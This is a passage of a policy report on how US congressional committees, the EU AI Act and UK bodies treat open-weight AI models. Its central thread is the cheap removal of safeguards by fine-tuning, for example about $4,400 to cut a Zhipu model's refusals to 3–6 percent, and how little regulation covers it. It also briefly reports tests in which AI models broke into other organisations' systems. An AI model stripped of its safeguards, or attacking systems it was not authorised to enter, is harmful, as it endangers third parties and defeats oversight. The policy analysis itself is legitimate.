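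The Trump administration's later measures have also been voluntary. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump then created a federal task force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

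The six signatories include Nvidia and Meta, which both publish open weights. All six agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors might examine open-weight models before release, and could remove the refusals to see how the models behave without them. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, who will not have the NSA's classified benchmarks unless the government shares them.

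### Letters to three companies

The House inquiry examined the use of Chinese models in American products. On April 29, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They accused the companies of threatening critical infrastructure by building on "Chinese Communist AI models", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026).

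In late July they wrote to DoorDash, the food-delivery company, in a milder tone. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, they now acknowledged that companies might choose Chinese models because the models were cheap, capable and easy to customise. They wanted to know where the models came from, how their developers had trained them, and whether those developers had used distillation to copy American models' abilities. They were also examining whether the United States had a good enough strategy for its own open-weight models.

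The companies supplied documents, written answers and briefings. The table draws on Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

| Company | What it used | What the committees learned |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models | They run on US-based servers. An assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls |
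| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as the base for its own coding model, Composer 2 | It will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk" |
| DoorDash | 25 families of Chinese models, each with at least $5,000 of computing and serving costs | Replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but it could replace most almost at once |

Only a model's users can give this kind of evidence. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or held a contract with one, so sales records would not have revealed their use of Chinese models. The public learned which model Composer 2 was built on only because an independent developer worked it out.

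DoorDash told the committees that it managed the risks by treating the models' outputs as untrusted and checking model files against digital fingerprints to detect tampering. Yeni Safak noted that the committees did not establish that any of the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data.

### What the report contains on safeguard removal

On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, with a separate classified annex. It has five main findings:

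- American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
- Price, customisation and near-leading performance drive adoption, and no American open-weight model offers a competitive combination.
- Much of Chinese developers' apparent progress depends on abilities they extracted from American models.
- China publishes open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on it.
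- The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss some differences in how they behave.

The chairmen raise safeguard removal in the foreword rather than as a separate finding. The passage is about Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai. An American AI company had reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. The chairmen add that people could strip its safeguards for "a few thousand dollars in compute".

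According to Bot Mutiny, the report's fifth finding is that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. That is far more than the $200 that Gade and colleagues spent on Llama 2 in 2023, but still a small sum for a criminal gang. Only one person has to pay it, because others can download the altered copy. Spread over 1,000 downloads, the cost is $4.40 each.

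The figures for Zhipu's model are more worrying than most measurements of this kind because the model could already build working attacks. Unlike Kimi K3, which attempted attacks with its safeguards intact, Zhipu's model apparently refused most of the time, so removing its safeguards greatly changed what a user could get from it.

The chairmen also point to South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is closer to evidence of real harm than any test, but an equally capable American open-weight model could presumably have worked just as well.

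The Homeland Security Committee did look directly at altered models on another occasion, in a closed-door demonstration of "jailbroken" AI. Researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counter-terrorism centre reported there that extremists were increasingly turning to models without guardrails. The committee mentioned the demonstration in July as background to the investigation. Because the session was private, the researchers' claim is hard to compare with the work of Tech Against Terrorism, which had found almost no sign of terrorists using the altered models it tested.

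### Where a model comes from and what someone has done to it

A Chinese model can be dangerous to the company that uses it even if nobody has altered it, and an altered American model can be dangerous to everyone else. Suppose researchers test an American and a Chinese model of equal ability, along with a copy of each that someone has altered to stop it refusing. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

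| Model | Harmful requests refused | Security flaws per 100 programs, ordinary prompts | Security flaws per 100 programs, prompts on topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, as released | 95% | 10 | 10 |
| American, altered | 5% | 10 | 10 |
| Chinese, as released | 95% | 10 | 20 |
| Chinese, altered | 5% | 10 | 20 |

Altering either the American or the Chinese model cuts its refusals from 95 to 5 percent. Only the Chinese models have the extra flaws, such as writing bad code for some customers, and these remain after the refusals are removed. A ban on Chinese models would protect companies from those flaws but leave the altered American model available to criminals, while a rule about safeguards would not address the flaws.

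The fourth column is based on a real concern. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. To show that a model's origin is the cause, researchers would have to run the same prompts on comparable American models. They would also need to test customised versions, since Airbnb and Anysphere don't use the models unmodified. Even then, they could miss a flaw that appears only with a prompt they didn't try.

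Other questions about origin need different evidence. The American developer's account records and server logs are the evidence for whether a model relies on distillation. Judging whether a company depends too heavily on the model requires looking at contracts, prices and how long a replacement would take, so DoorDash's estimate of six months is useful. When an American company runs the weights on its own servers, the common worry that Chinese AI services send users' data to China mostly doesn't apply.

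To assess altered models, officials need to know what a model can do without its refusals, how much it costs to remove them, and what marginal risk the altered copy poses. Officials can get help with these questions from testers, hosting sites and the police, but not from Airbnb's customer-service records.

Since January 2025, CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models and found serious security weaknesses, close ideological alignment with the Communist Party and consistently weak safeguards, according to another article in Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The ideological findings relate to the models' Chinese origin, but a developer in any country could release a model with weak safeguards, and that weakness matters less once someone has removed the safeguards.

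### How specific are the risks?

Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, found the committees "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks to companies that use Chinese models. The committees warned that ordinary tests might not detect problems, but Uren thought this was probably true of any AI system and that companies should allow for it wherever a model comes from, as DoorDash appeared to be doing. He was more worried that American companies would come to depend on Chinese models because they are good enough and much cheaper.

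His criticism is fair about the three companies, because the committees showed that Chinese models had spread widely but not that they had harmed their users. It is less fair to the passage on Zhipu, which gives a model, an ability and a price for removing the safeguards. But that passage is about what attackers might do to others, so it does little to show that Airbnb should stop using Qwen to summarise phone calls.

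Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more favourable. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes him as saying that companies will ignore security to save money, and that China knows this well. The chairmen make the same point with Huawei, whose cheap telecoms equipment spread through American networks before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison suits dependence on a supplier better than misuse, because an American company can, with effort, stop using a Chinese model, but anyone who wants to attack the company could still use the weights.

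### Twelve recommendations and American open weights

The committees made 12 recommendations. They want the federal government to keep Chinese models out of its systems and contracts, with narrow waivers, and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and components inside a product. These could help a company discover that its supplier had used an altered copy, if whoever altered it kept honest records.

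Other proposals would help in responding to attacks, whichever model the attacker used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would coordinate reports of AI-related incidents, and an independent board would investigate serious ones. The board could find out whether an attacker had used an altered model, which the public record rarely shows. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

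Uren's favourite proposal was a national programme to build American open-weight models. Developers would get public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to leading American models for training. The government would be an early buyer of the resulting models. Uren expected OpenAI and Anthropic to hate the idea of helping competitors learn from their models.

The programme is a sensible answer to dependence on China, but if it succeeds, it would produce more models like the Zhipu one that worries the committees. An American open-weight model equally good at hacking would be just as easy to download, and someone could probably remove its safeguards for a similar price. The proposed bans apply only to Chinese models, and the White House's review exempts open-weight models. Unless that changes, the programme's shared testing facilities may be the best place to find out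 what an American model can do without its safeguards before it is published.

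## How does the European Union bind developers of open-weight models?

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, so the European Commission's questions about open-weight models are mostly about how to apply that law or whether companies are obeying it. The Act requires the developer of a highly capable open-weight model to plan, before release, for people removing its safeguards. But a person who removes them will almost never take on a developer's duties, because the Commission's test depends on how much computing the change takes, and removing safeguards takes little.

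### Duties for general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from a written description. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many calculations.

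The duties fall on the model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name. They apply wherever the provider is based. Uploading weights for free download counts as supply if it is part of a commercial activity, and the provider is then the developer who uploads the weights, not the site that hosts them.

Providers of some open-source models are exempt from part of the rules, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

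| Duty | Ordinary models | Exempt open-source models | Models posing systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
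| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model from theft and other security threats | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and share the model without paying. Licences that forbid commercial use, or that require companies with many users to get separate permission, do not qualify. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate to the risk. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences, so they might not qualify.

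### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The duties that the EU waives for open-source models are mostly about transparency. Its lawmakers reasoned that these models help research and economic growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions has already been fairly transparent. They kept the copyright duties because a model's weights reveal little about its training data.

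That reasoning doesn't extend to safety. Letting people inspect a model's weights doesn't prevent someone from using it to attack a hospital, and publishing the weights makes misuse harder to stop. So once a model poses systemic risk, its provider must meet all the duties in the table, whatever the licence.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and serious enough to affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers may learn this before training starts, because they reserve computing power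 well in advance.

Providers can argue that their model doesn't belong in this class, but the European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. This rule is especially important for open weights. To escape the extra duties, the company behind Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, could try to show that Larch lacks the relevant capabilities, but it couldn't cite how reliably Larch refuses dangerous requests.

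A weakness of this system is that the standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by some months, so Larch's developer might argue that its model has fallen behind the leaders, even though an altered copy would be as useful to an attacker as before. The Commission could still designate Larch, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

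### Asking the public how to apply a law

The Commission consulted on its guidelines from April 22 to May 22, 2025. It invited comments from AI companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, much as NTIA had the year before, but it asked narrower questions. NTIA had asked whether the government should restrict open weights at all. The European Commission (2025) asked about matters such as what counts as a general-purpose model and when someone who alters one becomes a provider, which left little room for objections to the law itself.

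After the consultation, the Commission changed its proposed threshold for counting as a general-purpose model because it decided that some of the small research models among its examples were unrepresentative. It also showed a version of the guidelines to member states and took advice from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre, then published the guidelines that July. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

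Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which sets out detailed ways to meet the Act's requirements. They led working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Companies and other participants commented on successive drafts. They had until March 30, 2025, to answer a survey on the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Unlike a single request for comment, this process let participants compare each draft with the last and object again if the experts had ignored them.

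The final Code came out on July 10, 2025, and signing it is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the European Commission by other means that it does, and it may face more requests for information. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are among the most important publishers of open weights, are not on the list.

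### What developers must do before they publish weights

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists both "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and the way a developer releases a model as possible sources of systemic risk. It also defines a model to include versions with few or no safeguards. A signatory therefore can't assess only the version of Larch with its safeguards intact, which NTIA's 2024 template for judging risks would have allowed.

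An appendix to the *Code of Practice* sets out the requirements for testing (Zacherl, 2025, an online edition by one of the vice-chairs). Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and should normally have at least 20 business days. They must also check how well the safeguards survive attacks, including fine-tuning, to the extent that the case for release depends on those safeguards.

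Safeguards must be robust enough for how the developer plans to release the model, so safety training that is adequate for a closed model may be inadequate for an open-weight one. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and keeping the weights private at first.

If testers find that an altered Larch can carry out a serious attack, the developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case people get round the model's safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must fix the problem or withhold the model.

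The Code also mentions changing a model's licence as a way to restrict its use, but this is not very effective for open weights. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used in Chinese military projects, a use their licence expressly prohibited.

The developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk, though it must justify the standard to the AI Office. It must also submit a report on the model by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer sends an interim report immediately. This delay is tolerable for a closed model because the developer can still change it, but people could already be sharing altered copies of an open-weight model before officials receive the full report. Officials can ask questions earlier because the developer must notify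 them that the model is coming, but the Code doesn't require their approval for release.

Some duties continue after release. Samwald and colleagues suggest watching software repositories and public forums, which would let a developer find many of the altered copies that people advertise. Signatories to the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten days. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that its model was involved, although the Code requires signatories to check sources such as police and media reports. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

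### When does someone who alters a model become responsible?

People often alter open-weight models, mostly for harmless reasons, and the Commission didn't want every hospital that fine-tunes one to take on a developer's duties. It decided that a person who alters someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats an alteration that took more than a third of the computing used to train the original as a sign of such a change. The consultation draft used the same fraction, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

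For many language models, the number of calculations in training is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model processes in training. Suppose Larch has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, enough for the Act to presume that it poses systemic risk. The threshold for someone who alters Larch is a third of this, or 4 × 10²⁴.

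Now suppose that someone removes Larch's safeguards with further training on 15 million tokens (an invented figure, like the others).

| | Tokens | Calculations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Larch | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | 6.7 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Removing the safeguards | 15 million | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.000075% |

Removing the safeguards uses less than one part in 400,000 of the threshold. The model's size does not affect this fraction if the amounts of text stay the same, because the number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out. Even with a thousand times as much text, the removal would still be far below the threshold.

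Someone who can't determine or estimate how much computing went into Larch would use a fallback figure of a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which leads to the same answer. Costs also suggest this answer, since the $4,400 estimate for the Zhipu model is far below a third of the cost of developing a leading model, which would probably be tens of millions of dollars.

The person who removes a model's refusals could arguably still be held responsible. Removing them can greatly increase the danger the model poses, which looks like a significant change in systemic risk, and the computing threshold is only "indicative". But the Commission's FAQ describes the threshold as the specific circumstance in which people become providers, so anyone who used less computing power than that to remove safeguards would have a good defence.

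Someone who removes Larch's safeguards in an afternoon would therefore acquire none of the systemic-risk duties, even though a company that spends millions teaching the model dozens of new languages could acquire all of them.

The Commission's reasoning partly explains this. It holds those who heavily modify a model responsible because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk. Removing safeguards with little compute is easy to foresee, since it happens to most popular open-weight models, so it makes sense to expect the original provider to prepare for it. The Commission also acknowledged that few modifications met the threshold in 2025 and said it might change its approach.

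Other parts of the Act apply regardless of how much computing power someone uses. From December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The ban covers "nudification" apps, so a person who alters an image model and sells such an app could break the law even if they are not the model's provider.

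### The requests of August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers for failing to meet their duties. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order recalls and impose fines took effect on August 2, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview companies' staff during investigations. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

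Within weeks, the Commission used its power to demand information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed tests in which AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that Chinese companies had also received requests, according to *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (Anews, 2026).

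Virkkunen said the Commission sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 others, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq, however, puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. The safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model.

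The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover the duty to publish a summary of training data, so the Commission could ask the developer of a modest open-source model about its training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in early August that about 20 models lacked the required summary. But the developer of a modest model has no systemic-risk duties, so the Commission has little basis for asking it how easily people can remove the model's safeguards.

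The Commission did not name the companies at first because these were "simple requests for information", according to a spokesman quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Outsiders cannot tell whether it asked any open-weight developer about altered copies. The publicly known follow-up questions are about closed models. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

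The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it can take a larger share of a small company's turnover. (Anews gives 7 percent, which is the Act's maximum for banned practices.) The limit is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, but a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined €15 million, three quarters of its turnover. The Commission can reduce a fine for a company that has followed the Code.

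Checking the answers requires people who can test models. In the months before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

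Pour Demain and other groups also complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, Uuk reports. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' test results and their claims about how much computing they used. Test results should be easier to verify for open-weight models than for closed ones, since the AI Office can download the weights and test an altered copy itself. Claims about computing are as hard to check for open-weight models as for closed ones, because the AI Office can't tell from the weights how many calculations went into them.

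### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The Act gives outsiders a permanent role in enforcement. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a model may pose systemic risk, and the Commission can then designate it as a systemic-risk model even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. This is probably the best way for the EU to deal with a small open-weight model that turns out to be unusually good at something dangerous. But an alert after publication can only add duties for the developer, since the weights will already be available.

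The Advisory Forum represents businesses and civil society and has no enforcement powers. At its second meeting, on November 16, 2026, it elected one co-chair from a digital-rights group and another from a Portuguese AI company. According to Uuk, members discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents, and open weights were not among the options mentioned.

People who work for AI developers can also report suspected violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider. A report from inside a company may be the only way officials learn that the company knew its safeguards would fail and published the weights anyway.

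### Anonymous modifiers, foreign developers and existing copies

The provider rules do not cover most people who remove safeguards, and if they were extended to do so, the Commission would struggle to find many of those people. A lower computing threshold would mainly burden businesses and universities that fine-tune models openly, while someone using a false name on a hosting site could ignore it. A rule aimed at deliberate safeguard removal would be fairer to ordinary users, but officials would still have to identify the person responsible and prove what they had done.

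Foreign developers are easier to identify. The Act applies to them if they supply a model in the EU, and those whose models pose systemic risk must appoint a representative there. But fines would have little effect on a company that gives its weights away and has no European business.

A developer can also avoid becoming the provider in the EU by clearly excluding the EU from a model's distribution. If a German company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the provider. This gives officials a company to fine and discourages respectable businesses from using weights whose developer has refused to follow European rules.

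The Commission can order a provider to recall a model and can fine it for refusing, but a recall cannot remove copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. Larch's developer could at most take down its own page, ask Hugging Face to remove other copies, and publish a safer version.

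## How do an inquiry's findings differ from a binding rule, and do they lead to one?

The European Commission could threaten companies with fines because the EU had already passed the AI Act. The American and British inquiries had no such law to rely on, so they could only make recommendations. NTIA's 2024 report led to no regulation of open weights, and by early December 2026 neither the Commons committee's report nor the House chairmen's had led to a law. The US government issued one binding order in 2026, which barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from civilian federal agencies, but it came from a separate process and does not deal with safeguard removal.

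### Five differences

| | An inquiry's findings | A US regulation | A UK Act of Parliament | The DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody | The people and companies it covers | Anyone it covers | Civilian federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts |
| What a breach costs | Nothing, except perhaps embarrassment | Penalties set by the underlying statute | Penalties set by the Act | A supplier can lose government business |
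| What authority it needs | A mandate to ask questions | A statute giving the agency power over the subject | The agreement of Parliament | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Who can challenge it in court | Practically nobody | People and companies it harms | Nobody can have it struck down | DeepSeek |
| How it changes | Someone writes a new report | A new rulemaking, a new statute or a court ruling | Another Act | The homeland security secretary amends or withdraws it |

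A British company could still lawfully release an untested open-weight model after the Commons committee published its report on November 18, 2026. The same was true in the United States after NTIA's report. A witness who defies a congressional subpoena can go to prison for withholding evidence, but nobody faces a penalty for ignoring the committee's conclusions.

Findings can still change what companies do. Mint reports that Anysphere is considering dropping Chinese models from its coding tool Cursor, although no law requires it to. A company may switch early if it expects a ban or wants to sell to the government.

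### From a request for comment to a regulation

NTIA asked nine broad questions in 2024 but proposed no rule. Senior officials acknowledged at the time that the agency had no specific regulatory authority in this area, according to FedScoop's *Commerce opens comments on regulating certain influential AI models*. They would not say which agencies might have a role.

A US agency can regulate only where Congress has given it the power. The president can order an agency to use its existing powers, but cannot give it new ones. Suppose the Commerce Department wanted to make developers test an open-weight model with its refusals removed before they publish it. Normally it would have to:

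1. Find a statute that authorises such a rule.
2. Draft the rule and estimate its costs and benefits. A White House office reviews the most significant rules, which can take three months or more.
3. Publish the proposal in the Federal Register with its legal basis, and take comments, often for 30 to 60 days.
4. Answer the significant comments and revise the rule. If the new version departs too far from the proposal, Commerce has to consult again.
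5. Publish the final rule with its reasons, usually at least 30 days before it takes effect. Major rules wait 60 days, and Congress can vote to overturn them.
6. Defend the rule in court. Judges can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers, ignored important evidence or reasoned badly.

The comments in step 3 carry more weight than those NTIA received. Commenters are responding to exact wording, so a start-up can point to the clause that would put it out of business. If Commerce ignores a serious objection, the start-up can cite that when challenging the rule in court.

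For open weights, the first step, finding a law that authorizes restrictions, may be the hardest. NTIA suggested that restrictions might rest on existing laws "such as the Export Administration Act", or on a new one, but did not examine the question in detail. Congress had replaced most of that act in 2018. The newer law lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive technology and exempts the department from most of the usual rulemaking steps. In November 2026, for example, the department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely. It was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with comments.

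In January 2025 Commerce also used its export powers to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted weights that a developer has published. The exemption was deliberate, since export rules generally don't cover published information. Several analysts called it a loophole, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. Removing it would have invited a lawsuit over free speech. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule.

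### From a committee's recommendation to an Act

The Commons business committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, but it cannot introduce one. An individual MP could introduce the bill, but such bills rarely pass without ministers' support because the government controls most of the Commons' time.

So the committee first has to persuade ministers, whose formal reply is due in January. If they agree, they have to find room for a bill in the legislative programme, which the King's Speech sets out at the start of a session. Government lawyers then turn the recommendations into clauses and settle questions that a report can leave open. For example, the committee wants a regulator to control "high-risk" systems, so an Act would have to specify who decides which systems are high-risk, and by what test.

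Both Houses debate the bill's principles, examine it in detail, vote on amendments and agree on a single text, which becomes law when the King assents. Even then, many of its duties may not take effect until ministers make further regulations or a regulator writes codes of practice.

Britain's Online Safety Act took this route. The government published its plans in April 2019 and introduced the bill in March 2022, and it became law in October 2023. The act's first major safety duties for companies took effect in March 2025, almost six years after the plans appeared. But Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. It can move this quickly when ministers want a law badly enough and the opposition agrees, so the government's willingness matters more than the number of stages.

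British courts can declare that an Act of Parliament conflicts with human rights, including freedom of expression, but they cannot strike it down, so it stays in force unless Parliament changes it. But they can overturn a regulator's decision under the Act. If a new AI regulator blocked the release of Larch, the imaginary open-weight model from earlier, Larch's developer could argue in court that the regulator had exceeded its powers or acted unfairly. The developer could not sue over the committee's report, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament.

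### The DeepSeek order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on July 24, 2026. It took effect immediately, but the public did not learn of it until October 19, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Under the order, civilian agencies must stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove those they already have. They must also remove other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology.

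Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes a case in which an expert body's recommendation led to a binding order, because Congress had set up the connection in advance. A 2018 law created a council of officials from several agencies, which can take tips about risky suppliers from inside or outside government. The council reviews public and secret information and sends a recommendation to officials who have the power to act on it. The Department of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, while defence and intelligence officials decide for their own systems. NTIA's report, by contrast, went to a president who would have had to find both an agency to act on it and a law authorizing the action.

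The order does not apply to the general public or to national security systems, which come under separate authorities. Airbnb can keep using Chinese models to summarise phone calls, Hugging Face can keep hosting DeepSeek's weights, and anyone can download those weights and remove the safeguards. The order also does not prohibit agencies from using altered American models.

DHS's reasons also fit DeepSeek's app better than its weights. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department cited the collection of personal details, the transfer of users' prompts to China, and security flaws in the iPhone app. An agency that runs the weights on its own servers avoids most of these problems. DHS warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, but flaws in a phone app are poor evidence of that. Officials may still have good reason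 to ban both, since a single rule is easier to follow and inspecting weights for hidden behaviour is hard.

Agencies can ask for an exemption, a partial waiver or more time. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), they had 60 days from the date of the order to apply, and had to explain why they needed the product and how they would reduce the risk. If counted from July 24, that period ended on September 22, almost four weeks before the public notice. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a small supplier whose tool contained a DeepSeek model may have found out too late to ask its customer to apply. The secretary must review the order every year, and DeepSeek can ask a federal appeals court to review it.

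Courts sometimes overturn measures of this kind. In 2026 a federal judge found that the Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech by labeling it a "supply chain risk", according to EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). The department applied the label after the company refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of people in the United States. EFF, a digital-rights group, had filed briefs against the department in the case.

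Mullin signed the DeepSeek order four months before the House chairmen's report came out, so the report did not lead to the order, but the chairmen want to extend the restrictions to other Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. One of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, had proposed something similar 17 months earlier. In June 2025, he and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill that would have barred agencies from using AI made by companies tied to foreign adversaries without special approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*.

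Both chairmen are Republicans and will lose their posts in January 2027 because Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. A ban on Chinese models in government could still pass, since the 2025 bill had sponsors from both parties. The chairmen's other recommendations now depend on what the new majority wants to do about AI, which is not yet clear.

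### Is publishing weights protected speech?

A US law against publishing weights would face a First Amendment objection, because some lawyers argue that the amendment's protection of free speech covers weights. A purchasing rule mostly avoids this objection. According to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution raised this problem with an outright ban on Chinese open models and suggested purchasing rules as a more workable option.

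Chilson and Whitehair argued to NTIA in 2024 that model weights, like computer code, are speech because they communicate information to a computer. They relied on a 1996 ruling in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician whom the State Department had refused permission to publish an encryption program he wrote as a student. The court held that the program's source code, the version programmers write and read, was protected speech. It took the same view of object code, the version a machine runs, and compared it to a player piano roll, which is still music even though it instructs a machine.

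They also argued that the government could not easily require safeguards. A law that made developers train their models to answer certain prompts in ways the government prefers would regulate the content of speech, they said, and courts should apply their strictest test to it. A law requiring models to refuse certain requests could therefore be open to challenge even if it let developers publish any weights they liked.

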